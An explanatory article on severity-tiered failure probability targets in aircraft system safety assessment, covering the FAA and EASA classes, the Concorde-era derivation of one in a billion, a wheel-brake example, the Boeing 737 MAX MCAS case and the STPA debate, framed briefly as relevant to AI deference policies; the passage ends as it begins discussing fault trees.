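# Severity-tiered failure probability targets in aircraft safety assessment and their use for AI deference policies

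## The severity classes and where their targets came from

In an aircraft system safety assessment, a manufacturer shows, before a new type enters service, that equipment failures will be rare enough given the harm they could do. Regulators grade each possible failure by its effect and set a maximum probability for it, which is lower for worse effects. A fault that slightly raises the pilots' workload may occur many times in the life of one aircraft, but one that would destroy the aircraft should not occur in the life of the entire fleet. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) run closely matching schemes. The best-known number in both, one occurrence per billion flight hours for a catastrophic failure, goes back to the certification of Concorde.

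The method could also be used for AI deference policies, which are rules for when an AI system should act alone, ask a person or hand a decision over. The errors that such a policy lets through can differ in severity as much as equipment failures do. Anyone who uses the aviation table for this purpose has to know what its numbers measure and how much reasoning supports them.

### Five classes of failure condition

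The table grades failure conditions rather than individual failures. A failure is an occurrence that prevents a component from working as intended, whether the component stops working entirely or does the wrong thing. A failure condition is the resulting state of the aircraft. One or more failures or errors cause it or contribute to it, and the analyst defines it by its effect on the aircraft, its occupants or other people, taking account of the phase of flight, the weather and outside events. For example, a seized hydraulic pump is a failure, while loss of all hydraulic pressure on the approach to landing is a failure condition that many different failures could cause. The target applies to the condition, so it covers the combined probability of all the ways the condition could arise.

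The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) gives the current American severity classes and targets for transport category aeroplanes, the category that includes airliners. It is an advisory circular (AC 25.1309-1B), which is a published guide to showing compliance with a rule.

| Severity class | Effect on the aircraft | Effect on people other than the flight crew | Effect on the flight crew | Probability word | Target: average probability per flight hour |
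|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | None on safety or operational capability | Inconvenience | None on workload | None | None |
| Minor | Slight reduction in safety margins or functional capabilities | Physical discomfort | Slight increase in workload | Probable | On the order of 10⁻³ or less |
| Major | Significant reduction in the same | Physical distress, possibly injuries | Physical discomfort, or a significant increase in workload | Remote | On the order of 10⁻⁵ or less |
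| Hazardous | Large reduction in the same | Serious or fatal injury to a small number | Distress or workload so great that nobody can rely on the crew to do its tasks accurately or completely | Extremely remote | On the order of 10⁻⁷ or less |
| Catastrophic | Normally loss of the aircraft | Multiple fatalities | Fatalities or incapacitation | Extremely improbable | On the order of 10⁻⁹ or less |

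Below minor, each class in the table has a permitted probability one hundredth of that for the class above it. The figure for minor conditions is for reference only. The FAA requires no quantitative analysis of them and regards current airliners as meeting the figure through ordinary industry practice. Even for major conditions, a manufacturer can often rely on engineering judgment and the service record of similar equipment. Detailed numerical analysis is needed mostly for hazardous and catastrophic conditions.

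The number of deaths separates the hazardous class from the catastrophic class. The FAA counts two or more deaths as "multiple fatalities" in an assessment, so the definitions together allow at most one death in the hazardous class. Canada's regulator wanted any death to count as catastrophic. The FAA declined, citing its own long-standing safety findings, industry practice and the need to stay consistent with EASA.

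Where a target is given as "on the order of" a value, the FAA will accept a calculated probability up to twice that value for a remote condition and up to three times for an extremely remote or extremely improbable one. A catastrophic condition calculated at 3 × 10⁻⁹ can therefore still pass. Larger factors are possible case by case. The FAA allows this tolerance because component failure rates are seldom known precisely enough to support a sharp limit, and a calculation that combines several rates is subject to the uncertainty in each.

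### What the targets mean for a fleet

Every target in the table is an average probability per flight hour. This is the number of occurrences that engineers predict over the operating life of all aircraft of the type, divided by the total hours those aircraft will fly. Analysts usually calculate the probability of the condition on a flight of mean duration and divide it by that duration. If the average flight lasts four hours and the chance of the condition on such a flight is four in a billion, the average probability per flight hour is 10⁻⁹. If the condition can arise only in a short phase of flight, such as landing, the analyst instead divides the probability per flight by one hour, however long the flight lasts, so that time spent cruising does not lower the figure.

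These targets are easier to picture across a fleet. If 1,000 aircraft each fly 60,000 hours before retirement, they fly 60 million hours in all. Over that time, a single minor failure condition exactly at its ceiling of 10⁻³ per flight hour would occur about 60,000 times, or 60 times per aircraft. A major one at 10⁻⁵ would occur about 600 times, and a hazardous one at 10⁻⁷ about 6 times. For a catastrophic one at 10⁻⁹, the expected number is 0.06, so the chance that the fleet ever experiences it is roughly one in seventeen.

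These figures fit the FAA's verbal definitions fairly well. Engineers expect a probable condition at least once in the life of each aircraft. They do not expect a remote condition on every aircraft, though it may happen several times across a number of them. An extremely remote condition may happen a few times in the total life of all aircraft of the type, and engineers do not expect an extremely improbable one at all in that time.

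The verbal definitions cover the whole life of an aircraft type, while the numerical targets are per flight hour, so the two match less well as fleets grow. If 10,000 aircraft each fly the same 60,000 hours, a catastrophic condition at 10⁻⁹ per hour has an expected count of 0.6, which is hard to describe as something nobody anticipates. The FAA partly acknowledges this problem. Its stated aim in using the term "extremely improbable" is that the condition should not occur on any transport category aeroplane to which the standard applies. But it judges one type certificate at a time, so in practice it asks each applicant for a conservative showing that covers the applicant's own type. A very successful type may therefore meet the hourly target and still fall short of the verbal definition.

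### The rule, the circular and the industry practices

The legally binding targets are stated in words, with no number attached to any severity class. They appear in section 25.1309 of Title 14 of the US Code of Federal Regulations, which the FAA last rewrote in *System Safety Assessments* (2024), effective on 26 September 2024. Under paragraph (b), each catastrophic failure condition must be extremely improbable and must not result from a single failure, each hazardous one must be extremely remote, and each major one must be remote. Section 25.4 defines those terms, also in words. The revision also added limits on latent failures, which go undetected when they occur.

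The numbers come from the circular, which has no legal force. A manufacturer may propose another way of showing compliance, and the FAA promises to consider it. The FAA describes meeting the numbers as "some, but not necessarily sufficient, evidence" of compliance. A calculated probability of 10⁻⁹ does not show that a condition is extremely improbable if relevant experience indicates that it can happen.

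Below the circular come two recommended practices from SAE International, an engineering standards body. ARP4754 gives guidelines for developing civil aircraft and their systems, and ARP4761 gives methods for assessing their safety. The FAA accepts these methods as valid when an applicant applies them correctly, but does not oblige anyone to use them. They supply most of the day-to-day vocabulary of the field, including the names of its main stages:

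- The functional hazard assessment (FHA) is the systematic review of functions that identifies failure conditions and assigns each one a severity class.
- The preliminary system safety assessment (PSSA) is the analysis of a proposed design that turns the targets into requirements on its parts.
- The system safety assessment (SSA) is the analysis of the finished design that shows whether it meets those requirements.

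The rule also has exceptions, some of them for cases where the FAA considers a probability target unusable. Paragraph (b) does not apply to certain flight control jams, because compliance would require numerical probabilities that the FAA considers impractical to determine. It also does not apply to certain escape equipment and emergency lighting, because too many different circumstances can lead to an evacuation for anyone to work out how often each will occur. The FAA instead prescribes particular design features or reliability demonstrations. Crew mistakes stay within the assessment, but the FAA does not consider it feasible to assign them probabilities. It asks whether the pilots will recognise the failure and whether the action required of them is reasonable. If so, the FAA allows correct action to be assumed in the analysis.

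### How regulators arrived at one in a billion

Aircraft rules mentioned probability long before they put a number on it. Early codes prescribed the details of parts. *Understanding 'one in a billion' in aircraft system safety assessments* (Vincent, 2021), written for the International Federation of Airworthiness, cites one that told designers to guard chain sprockets so that the chain could not jam. According to the paper, American rules then began to require that no "probable malfunction" should disable a system on which safe flight depended. In the early 1960s, automatic landing required a further change, because the systems had too many connections and dependencies for an inspector to see that they were safe. Authorities responded by stating the level of safety they expected and leaving the designer to demonstrate it by analysis and test. Concorde's highly complex systems accelerated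 the change.

The British Civil Aviation Authority supplied the arithmetic, first in the standard for Concorde and then in its general airworthiness requirements. The FAA sets out the history in an appendix to the 2024 circular. The reasoning runs as follows:

1. Severe accidents happen about once per million flight hours, a rate of 10⁻⁶.
2. About a tenth of them result from hazards in the design of aircraft systems, so all such hazards together should cause no more than one severe accident per ten million hours: 10⁻⁶ × 0.1 = 10⁻⁷.
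3. An aircraft has at most 100 catastrophic failure conditions that arise from its systems.
4. Equal shares of the allowance give each condition 10⁻⁷ ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour.

The Concorde standard went only as far as the second step. It set numerical limits for the lesser classes but none for an individual catastrophic condition, on the principle that no single failure should be able to cause a catastrophe, however improbable. The total of 10⁻⁷ covered all catastrophic conditions together. Checking it meant analysing every relevant hazard on the aircraft and adding up the results, which the British authority came to regard as onerous and somewhat impractical. Steps 3 and 4 removed the need for this by giving each condition its own limit, so the hydraulics engineers could show that their system complied without waiting for the electrical engineers.

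The Joint Aviation Authorities (JAA), the body that harmonised European aviation rules before EASA, was more candid about the third step. Its *System Design and Analysis*, the European counterpart of the American circular of 1988, says that the assumption of about 100 conditions was made "arbitrarily". The FAA's history differs on the number as well, saying that the British assumed no more than 100. Equal shares are certain to keep the total within 10⁻⁷ only if 100 is an upper bound rather than a rough estimate.

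Sources also differ on the historical accident rate behind the target. The JAA text puts the historical risk of a serious accident from operational and airframe-related causes at about one per million flight hours. Vincent starts from roughly four accidents per million hours worldwide in the 1970s, from all causes. A tenth of that is 4 × 10⁻⁷, and he explains the final 10⁻⁷ as a deliberate improvement on the record. The target therefore holds new aircraft to the existing standard by the JAA's account, but to one four times better by Vincent's. The two rates may differ because they count different accidents. Both the 10⁻⁷ and the tenth used to derive it are round numbers, and the FAA describes the tenth as a rough estimate.

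The assumed count of 100 affects what the target achieves more than any other part of the derivation. In the fleet of 60 million flight hours, 100 catastrophic conditions at the ceiling would produce an expected 6 accidents, even though each condition alone has only a small chance of ever occurring. If a more complicated aircraft had 1,000 such conditions, each would still comply when checked individually, but together they would sum to 1,000 × 10⁻⁹ = 10⁻⁶ per flight hour. That is ten times the allowance for systems and equal to the severe-accident rate from all causes that the British authority started from. A fleet flying the same hours would have an expected 60 accidents from its systems alone.

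The number of catastrophic conditions depends partly on how analysts describe the aircraft. Vincent points out that, at the level of the whole aircraft, only a few conditions are catastrophic, such as an unrecoverable loss of control or the loss of all displayed information when the pilots are flying on instruments. The list is longer at the level of individual systems, because several systems can each cause the same loss of control. A manufacturer who divided one condition into ten narrower ones would gain ten allowances instead of one without making the aircraft any safer. However, the targets are upper limits, so an aircraft reaches the worst-case sum only if every condition is exactly at its limit. A design with 1,000 conditions that average a tenth of the permitted probability would still have a total probability of 10⁻⁷.

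The FAA says these probability values "do not represent FAA accident-rate goals or expectations" and serve only to evaluate hazards that lend themselves to statistical control, as one part of a larger method. It has kept the Concorde figures because aircraft designed under that method have had an acceptable safety record. That is a reasonable ground for keeping the number, but weaker evidence that the number is right. The record reflects the whole method, including redundant systems, physical separation, crew warnings and engineering judgment, so it cannot show how much the choice of 10⁻⁹ contributed. A target of 10⁻⁸ with the same design principles might have produced much the same record. Service experience therefore does not support using 10⁻⁹ in another field without the rest of the method.

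The FAA's history contains no comparable calculation for the middle of the table. The British authority assigned probabilities to the lesser classes, but the appendix gives no accident rate from which 10⁻⁵ or 10⁻⁷ could be derived. Vincent describes the intermediate classes as a matter of proportion, needed to fill the space between the worst outcome, which has a target, and the most trivial, which has none. The regular factor of a hundred seems to have been chosen for convenience, and it is not based on any estimate of how much worse a hazardous condition is than a major one.

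### From three classes to five

The safety criteria in section 25.1309 that the FAA revised in 2024 dated from 1970, but American guidance had no numerical targets until 1982. On 7 September of that year, the FAA issued its first circular on the subject, AC 25.1309-1, to keep the growing number of safety-critical systems from raising the chance of a catastrophic accident. The circular adopted the British probabilities almost unchanged but replaced the four British hazard categories with three categories of function: non-essential, essential and critical. Non-essential corresponded to minor, essential to both major and hazardous, and critical to catastrophic.

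The second version, the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (1988), graded failure conditions instead of functions. This was more precise, because one function can fail in several ways. A blank altimeter and one that shows a believable but false height have both lost the same function, but the second is usually far more dangerous. The circular kept three classes, minor, major and catastrophic, and matched them with the terms probable, improbable and extremely improbable. The major class ranged from a significant increase in crew workload to a crew that could no longer do its job reliably. The circular called for smaller probabilities for the more severe major conditions but set no separate target for them. The FAA conceded that the improbable range was broad and advised applicants to agree early with the certification office on an acceptable probability for each major condition.

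The European JAA text is nearly identical to the American circular of 1988, except that it keeps "hazardous" as a fourth class and splits "improbable" into "remote" and "extremely remote". EASA took over the scheme, and its first certification standard for large aeroplanes, issued in October 2003, adopted changes to section 1309 that an American advisory group had recommended. The United States followed in 2024. During those two decades, a manufacturer who wanted approval on both sides of the Atlantic had to satisfy two sets of texts. The wish to end this duplication, shared by almost every organisation that commented on the American proposal, shaped much of the final rule. The 2024 circular completed the present list of five classes, which includes "no safety effect".

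In American rules from the 1940s and 1950s, "extremely remote" meant what "extremely improbable" means now. The FAA notes that two sections of the airliner rules, 25.933 and 25.937, use "extremely remote" in its old sense, and that the new definition does not apply to them. Applying the modern target for "extremely remote" to those sections would allow failures a hundred times as likely as intended.

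### Other aircraft, other numbers

The figures in the table apply to airliners. The FAA at first used the airliner standards for small aeroplanes, then departed from them. Since March 1999 its guidance has sorted small aeroplanes into four certification classes, each with its own criteria for failure probabilities and for the rigour of software development. The current version is *System Safety Analysis and Assessment for Part 23 Airplanes* (AC 23.1309-1E, 2011).

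The argument for the change is that a more lenient failure target can lower the total number of deaths in small aeroplanes, provided that the equipment prevents more accidents than its own failures cause. According to the FAA, most accidents in general aviation, which is flying outside the airlines and the military, follow from pilots' decisions, often because the pilot has lost track of terrain or weather or has too much to do. Displays that show the ground ahead, the weather and the aircraft's position address these problems. If the regulator demands extreme reliability of such displays, the price rises and owners of small aeroplanes go without them. These owners avoid the risk of a display failing but keep the larger risk of a pilot flying into a hillside.

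The FAA cites as evidence a study of Capstone, its programme in Alaska to demonstrate new avionics, and reports a significant safety benefit and lower accident rates. The study most directly supports the value of the equipment. The case for four tiers of targets also requires the FAA's judgment that, without them, these installations would have cost too much, especially in the two lowest classes. That judgment is plausible, but it depends on prices, and the trade-off would change if making the equipment reliable became cheap.

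The FAA's document record lists the 2011 circular as active, although the guidance covers the small-aeroplane rule only up to Amendment 23-62. ASTM, another standards body, now also publishes practices in this area. Its *Standard Practice for Safety Assessment of Systems and Equipment in Small Aircraft* adds a "negligible" severity class to the familiar four and lets an assessor choose between qualitative and quantitative methods. Another practice, ASTM (2024), still refers to the FAA circular. According to the company Lectromec, it offers a simplified, qualitative assessment for the smallest aircraft, those that carry no more than six passengers. For these aircraft, the assessor can use the probability words without calculating a rate.

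EASA wrote a special condition, SC-VTOL, for electric aircraft that take off and land vertically. Vincent reported in 2021 that EASA planned a limit of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour for catastrophic failures in "Category Enhanced", which covers aircraft that will carry passengers over congested areas. Minor failures may occur at up to 10⁻³ per flight hour. Both limits match the airliner table, although an air taxi carries only a few people. A private aeroplane with as many seats can qualify under more lenient criteria. The number of people on board cannot explain this difference, but an air taxi carries paying members of the public and flies over people who never agreed to the risk.

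## Classifying failure conditions by severity

Engineers must assign each failure condition to a severity class before they can apply the targets in the severity table. They do this in the functional hazard assessment (FHA), which they start early in a project and revise as the design develops. The class determines the permitted probability, how deeply the manufacturer must analyse the condition, and how rigorously it must develop the equipment. If engineers choose too mild a class, the aircraft can be unsafe even if they do all the later work correctly.

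The usual teaching example is the wheel brakes of an imaginary airliner, the S18. ARP4761 includes a wheel-brake example, and SAE International's *Contiguous Aircraft/System Development Process Example* (AIR6110) gives a fuller one. *Contract-based design and safety analysis of an aircraft wheel brake system* (Bozzano, Cimatti and colleagues, 2015) describes the system in detail and reworks AIR6110 with mathematical methods for checking designs.

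The S18 carries 300 to 350 passengers on flights of about five hours. It has eight braked wheels, four on each main landing gear. When a pilot presses a pedal, a computer works out how hard to brake each wheel and opens valves that let hydraulic pressure through. The computer also provides anti-skid, which eases the pressure when a wheel starts to slide. If the main hydraulic circuit or the computer fails, a second circuit takes over, and the pedals control its valves mechanically. A precharged hydraulic tank backs up the second circuit and holds enough pressure to stop the aircraft.

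### Functions and the ways they can fail

An FHA begins with a list of functions. The S18 has nine at the top level, including control in the air, control on the ground and the supply of power. Engineers break each one into narrower functions. Control on the ground includes slowing the aircraft, and the wheel brakes provide the main stopping force. The brakes have four functions: slowing the aircraft, helping to steer it when the pilot brakes harder on one side, stopping the wheels spinning as the landing gear retracts, and holding the aircraft still when it is parked.

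The FAA asks engineers to look for failure conditions at three levels: the whole aircraft, the system and the individual piece of equipment. An aircraft-level condition, such as being unable to slow down on the runway, applies whatever equipment the aircraft uses. System-level conditions depend on the design. For example, a computer that controls the brakes may apply them when nobody has pressed a pedal. At equipment level, engineers look for items that could injure people or endanger the aircraft even while the system keeps working, such as a pressure bottle that could burst.

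For each function, engineers then consider how it could fail. It may stop completely or partly, or it may work incorrectly, including by operating when it shouldn't. In each case, they ask whether the crew would know. The standards call a failure "annunciated" if the aircraft reports it to the crew. Engineers also consider what happens if a function fails along with others in the same system or related functions in other systems, because losing two together may be worse than losing either alone.

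The FAA relies on experienced engineering judgment and early discussion with the manufacturer to decide whether the list of failure conditions is complete, because no calculation can show that it is. It wants every relevant engineering department to take part, including structures, propulsion and flight test. For a simple system that closely resembles an approved one, engineers can take the list from a design review and the earlier system's service record. For a complex system, they have to work through the possible failures systematically, singly and in combination.

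### From effects to a class

Next, engineers judge what each failure condition would do to the aircraft, the pilots, the other people on board and anyone nearby, such as ground crew. The answer often changes with the phase of flight and with whether the crew knows about the failure. The aircraft-level assessment in the 1996 edition of ARP4761 shows how far the class can move:

| Failure condition | Phase | Expected effect | Severity class |
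|---|---|---|---|
| Unannounced loss of the ability to slow down | Landing or rejected takeoff | The aircraft runs off the end of the runway at high speed | Catastrophic |
| Announced loss of the same | Landing | The crew chooses a more suitable airport, alerts the emergency services and prepares passengers for an overrun | Hazardous |
| Unannounced loss of the same | Taxiing | The aircraft hits a building, a vehicle or another aircraft at low speed | Major |
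| Announced loss of the same | Taxiing | The crew steers clear of obstacles and calls for a tug | No safety effect |
| Uncommanded slowing after the decision speed | Takeoff | The aircraft cannot take off and runs off the end of the runway at high speed | Catastrophic |

The same loss of function appears in four classes. A warning before landing gives the crew time to find a longer runway and have fire engines waiting, even though the brakes still don't work. Above the decision speed, V1, the crew can no longer count on stopping within the runway and so should continue the takeoff.

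At system level, AIR6110 states the safety requirements with the probability words, so the class follows from the word. Bozzano and colleagues pick out five requirements:

- Loss of all wheel braking during landing or a rejected takeoff must be extremely remote, which corresponds to hazardous. The requirement covers both announced and unannounced loss.
- Loss of braking on one side, together with loss of the rudder or nose-wheel steering, must also be extremely remote.
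- Uncommanded braking that locks all the wheels before V1 must be extremely remote.
- Uncommanded braking of all the wheels after V1 must be extremely improbable, which corresponds to catastrophic.
- Undetected braking of a single wheel during takeoff, without locking it, must be extremely improbable.

Unannounced loss of all wheel braking is therefore hazardous here, whereas unannounced loss of all ability to slow down was catastrophic in the earlier table. This is probably because an airliner can also slow down by other means, such as reverse thrust, which may still work if the brakes fail. The two requirements on uncommanded braking of all the wheels differ because an aircraft that has not reached V1 can still stop on the runway.

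Heat probably explains the last requirement, which looks out of place because seven wheels still roll freely. A brake that drags throughout the takeoff can become hot enough to start a fire, and a crew unaware of the problem will retract the hot wheel into the body of the aircraft. The same fault would be much less dangerous if detected, because the crew could leave the landing gear down to cool.

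Partial loss of braking is subject to a separate rule instead of the ordinary severity classes. Under section 25.735(b)(1) of the American regulations, a single failure in the brake system may at most double the aircraft's stopping distance under braking. The FAA limits the effect because such failures can happen in too many circumstances for anyone to determine their outcome or frequency. If the same failure also affects something else, such as the wing panels that help slow the aircraft, the ordinary severity classes apply.

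Because the severity of a failure depends so much on whether the crew knows about it, the FAA treats loss of a warning as a separate failure condition. It classifies this loss as major by default, and a manufacturer must justify any lower classification. If a system failure would be catastrophic without a warning, the combination of that failure and a failed warning must be extremely improbable.

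Engineers also consider circumstances that could make a failure's effect worse, such as bad weather, a long flight, smoke in the cockpit or a distant diversion airport. Its effect could be less severe if another system does the same job or the crew notices the problem and deals with it. Engineers need to combine such factors only if they expect them to occur together. The severity class does not depend on whether the law requires the equipment. Transponders are compulsory on many aircraft but may cause only minor failure conditions, while an optional autopilot may cause catastrophic ones.

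### Why severity comes before probability

Engineers have to classify a failure condition's severity without considering how likely it is, because the severity class determines the permitted probability. Otherwise they would count the condition's rarity twice, first to justify a more lenient target and then to meet it. For example, if a team classified a condition that would destroy the aircraft as hazardous instead of catastrophic because its causes are rare, the permitted probability would be a hundred times higher even though the consequences are the same.

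According to the FAA, identifying and classifying failure conditions is "necessarily qualitative", while the later assessment of probability may be qualitative or quantitative. Where the effects are complex, engineers may need simulator sessions or flight tests to find out how the aircraft would behave. But they still choose the class by matching those effects to verbal definitions, which means judging whether a reduction in safety margins is "significant" or "large". For a hazardous condition involving a large loss of margin or an overworked crew, the manufacturer should also show that the aircraft and crew retain enough capability to prevent a catastrophe.

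Classifying severity is not fully separate from estimating likelihood. Engineers judge likelihood when they decide which bad circumstances might coincide, and they make a larger judgment about it when they rely on pilots to respond correctly.

### When crew action can lower the class

A manufacturer may classify a failure condition as less severe because the crew can be expected to contain it, but only after checking three things. The system must provide the indication the crew depends on, whatever the cause of the failure or the phase of flight. The crew must recognise the indication. And it must be reasonable to expect the crew to complete the required action successfully and in time.

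The FAA expects engineers to consult pilots, maintenance staff and human factors specialists, who study how people perceive and act under working conditions. In complicated situations, engineers may have to confirm the result in a simulator or in flight. The crew's action must not demand exceptional skill or strength or interfere with other safety tasks, and the flight manual must include it. Engineers must also work out what happens if the crew responds late or not at all. If that outcome is severe, further requirements on warnings apply. The FAA also says that crew action should not replace sound system design.

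After these checks, the analyst may assume that the crew acts correctly, since the FAA does not consider numerical estimates of crew error feasible. The argument against such estimates is that a pilot's chance of error depends heavily on context. Engineers can measure a valve's failure rate over many hours of similar use, but a pilot may handle a fault easily on a clear morning and miss the same fault at night with three alarms sounding. A regulatory expert quoted in *Evaluation of System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) for Improving Aviation Safety* (Thomas and Van Houdt, 2024) says that assigning a number to human performance is misleading because it ignores context and normal behaviour.

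An assessment that leaves out the probability of crew error can miss a catastrophic risk. Suppose a fault is major when the crew handles it correctly and catastrophic when the crew does not, and that it occurs at the ceiling for major conditions, 10⁻⁵ per flight hour. If crews mishandle it once in a hundred times, it destroys aircraft at a rate of 10⁻⁵ × 10⁻² = 10⁻⁷ per flight hour, a hundred times the catastrophic target. To meet that target, crews could mishandle it no more than once in 10,000 times. An assessment that assumes crews always respond correctly will show full compliance at either error rate.

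### How mild conditions combine into severe ones

Engineers usually classify failure conditions one system at a time, assuming the rest of the aircraft is working. The FAA warns that individually minor or major conditions may be hazardous or catastrophic together. The S18 requirement on one-sided braking is an example. If only the left brakes work, the aircraft pulls to the left, and the pilot can correct this with the rudder or the nose wheel. If those have failed too, the pilot may be unable to keep the aircraft on the runway.

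Combinations of failures are most dangerous when each failure condition is rated mild only because the other system is assumed to work. When the S18's brake computer fails, the aircraft loses both normal braking and anti-skid. The pilots can still brake through the second circuit, but the wheels may skid. An engineer who assessed each loss on the assumption that the other system still worked would understate the severity of both.

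Examining every combination is rarely practical. An aircraft with 200 failure conditions has 19,900 possible pairs and even more groups of three. Engineers therefore look for shared causes, such as a common power supply, a sensor that feeds several systems, or equipment installed in the same part of the aircraft. For highly integrated designs, the FAA recommends starting from the functions of the whole aircraft and working down, because separate assessments of each system can miss a resource that several systems share.

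Separate faults can also combine to overload the crew. Several small faults may each add only slightly to the workload, but together they can trigger so many alarms and checklists that the pilots miss an important one. The FAA notes that the total number of failure conditions may affect how well a crew performs.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing's assessment of the 737 MAX relied on pilots to contain a failure involving the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), a piece of flight control software, but on two flights they were unable to do so. Boeing added MCAS because the aircraft's larger engines changed its handling at a high angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. When a sensor showed that this angle was too high, MCAS tilted the horizontal stabiliser on the tail to push the nose down. It operated only when the pilots were flying by hand with the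 wing flaps retracted.

According to a September 2019 recommendation report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), Boeing had considered the possibility of MCAS activating when it should not, and had rated this as major. It assumed that pilots would notice the nose dropping, pull back on the control column and use the trim switches to return the stabiliser to its position. If the stabiliser kept moving, they would follow an existing procedure to cut power to its electric motor. The Indonesian accident report, published the following month, gives the assumed reaction time as three seconds.

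Boeing had tested these assumptions with pilots in a simulator, but the NTSB found that the tests reproduced only the stabiliser's movement. They did not include the faulty sensor reading that could trigger MCAS, or the other warnings that such a reading would cause. The simulator pilots therefore had one clear problem to solve instead of the several that the accident crews faced at once.

The severity class also affected the design. MCAS took its reading from only one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors, so one bad sensor could activate it. Boeing rated unintended activation as major. A catastrophic rating would have ruled out this design under the rule against catastrophic single failures, and even a hazardous rating would normally have required a detailed safety analysis. The Indonesian investigators concluded that, given the incorrect assumptions about the crew, relying on a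 single sensor had met all the certification requirements.

In the original design, MCAS could move the stabiliser by up to 0.6 degrees at high speed. After flight tests, Boeing extended it to lower speeds, where it could move the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees in one activation. It could also activate again a few seconds after the pilot had corrected it if the sensor still gave a high reading. The rating remained major. In October 2019, the Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel from the FAA, NASA and nine other aviation authorities, found that Boeing had not updated the certification documents to reflect the changes, and that the documents did not evaluate MCAS as a complete function.

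On 29 October 2018, Lion Air Flight 610 took off from Jakarta with a miscalibrated sensor. The control column shook in a false stall warning, the airspeed and altitude displays disagreed, and MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down. The aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. A different crew had faced the same fault in the same aircraft the day before and landed safely after cutting power to the stabiliser motor. On 10 March 2019, another false sensor reading activated MCAS on Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302, and 157 people died. That crew also cut the power but could not move the stabiliser by hand.

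The NTSB found that the pilots' responses on all three flights did not match Boeing's assumptions. It recommended that the FAA require manufacturers to consider every alert and indication a failure could produce when estimating how pilots will respond. The Indonesian investigators noted that Boeing's assumptions were consistent with industry guidelines. The fault therefore lay partly in the industry's shared method, and another manufacturer following the same guidelines could have made the same mistake.

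Congress responded with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of 2020. Section 115 directed the FAA to require system safety assessments that consider the effects of individual failures on the whole aeroplane, along with realistic pilot response times. The FAA's 2024 circular carries out part of this by asking manufacturers to document failure modes and pilots' response times to them. A reviewer can now more easily find and challenge an assumption such as a three-second response time. But once a manufacturer has justified the assumption, it may still treat the correct response as certain, so the outcome depends on how realistic the supporting tests are.

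### The challenge from STPA

Some engineers think the method needs replacing, or at least supplementing. The leading figure among them is Nancy Leveson of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who developed System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). Her *Applying Systems Thinking to Safety Requirements* describes the traditional view, in which accidents come from chains of failures and engineers prevent them by making parts more reliable or by placing barriers between one failure and the next. One of her examples is a requirement that uncommanded braking of all the wheels after V1 occur less than 5 × 10⁻⁹ times per flight. This limits how often the brakes misbehave but does not specify when the software should apply them.

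Analysts using STPA first draw the system as a set of controllers, including people and software, that give commands and receive information. For each command, they ask when it would be dangerous to give it, withhold it or give it at the wrong time. Then they ask why a controller might do so, and in particular why the action might seem right given the information available. This can expose accidents in which every part works as specified but the specification is wrong. For example, a brake computer might withhold braking on a wet runway because its software treats slowly turning wheels as a sign that the aircraft is still in the air.

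Leveson and colleagues applied STPA to the wheel-brake example in ARP4761 and concluded that STPA identified hazards the ARP4761 process had omitted, particularly ones involving software, human factors and operations. Their conclusion is quoted in the 2014 mailing-list discussion *A comparison of STPA and ARP 4761*. A related paper, *A Comparison of SAE ARP 4761 and STPA Safety Assessment Processes*, argues more broadly that automated systems have become so complex that engineers have more trouble recognising faulty requirements and harmful interactions than they once did.

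Other safety engineers questioned how much one example could prove. Matthew Squair pointed out that the comparison set a published worked example against a fresh analysis of the same system. Ladkin (2014) replied that this was a standard way to compare methods and agreed that the field must improve on its traditional techniques, but he was wary of generalising too far from the result. Squair's point is serious because people who write teaching examples want to show the steps clearly and have little reason to list every hazard. A fairer trial would give two equally skilled teams the same new system and the same amount of time.

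Thomas and Van Houdt report something closer to such a trial. About 20 FAA specialists, and others from EASA, NASA, Brazil's aviation authority and the International Civil Aviation Organization, learned STPA and applied it to real systems that had already gone through the standard process. They found flaws that the original teams had missed. They then compared their results with problems that had emerged in service, which neither they nor the original teams had known about beforehand. Most believed that STPA would have caught the 737 MAX problems more reliably than current practice.

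The flaws found in real systems are stronger evidence than the opinion about the 737 MAX. That opinion came from people who already knew what had gone wrong, and some of them had missed part of the discussion of the accidents. Thomas co-wrote the *STPA Handbook* with Leveson, and Van Houdt was one of the project's sponsors at the FAA. The project did not test STPA on a full certification programme, and the report says teams usually need a facilitator with years of experience, which few organisations have.

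The 737 MAX also only partly supports the claim that traditional methods miss hazards, because Boeing's FHA did include unintended activation of MCAS but rated its severity too low. A longer list of hazards would not have corrected that. STPA might still have helped by making analysts ask what the pilots would see and why they might fail to act, although engineers who fully apply the FAA's checks on crew action ask much the same questions.

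At the end of 2023, SAE International replaced its own 1996 guidelines with *Guidelines for Conducting the Safety Assessment Process on Civil Aircraft* (2023), known as ARP4761A. The new edition added safety assessments of the whole aircraft, an analysis of how one failure can set off others, and guidance on analysing safety with computer models of the design. These additions mainly address interactions between systems, which can be missed when each system is assessed separately. They do less to address mistaken assumptions about pilots. SAE International allows that other processes may be equally effective, so manufacturers can propose STPA. However, according to Thomas and Van Houdt, the FAA has no guidance yet for applicants who want to submit an STPA analysis or for the staff who would review it.

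## Dividing a target among components and setting the rigour of development

A probability target applies to a failure condition, but each supplier of a pump, valve or computer has to know how reliable its own part must be. Engineers work this out in the preliminary system safety assessment (PSSA), while the design is still a proposal and easy to change. They sketch an architecture, estimate whether it could meet the target, and adjust the design or the demands on its parts until it could. The PSSA specifies the maximum probability of failure for each part, which parts must fail independently of one another, and how carefully teams must develop each function and item.

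The FAA draws the process as a V, with analyses of proposed designs going down the left side and system safety assessments (SSAs) of finished designs going up the right. An aircraft safety assessment then considers all the SSAs together, because the rule covers systems both individually and in relation to one another.

### Fault trees and minimal cut sets

Engineers usually divide a target with a fault tree, a diagram that traces a failure condition down to the combinations of failures that can cause it. The tree branches at gates. An OR gate joins causes that are each enough on their own, and their probabilities add. An AND gate joins causes that must all occur, and their probabilities multiply if the causes are independent. Adding probabilities overstates the total because it double-counts cases where two causes occur together, but the excess is negligible when the probabilities are small.

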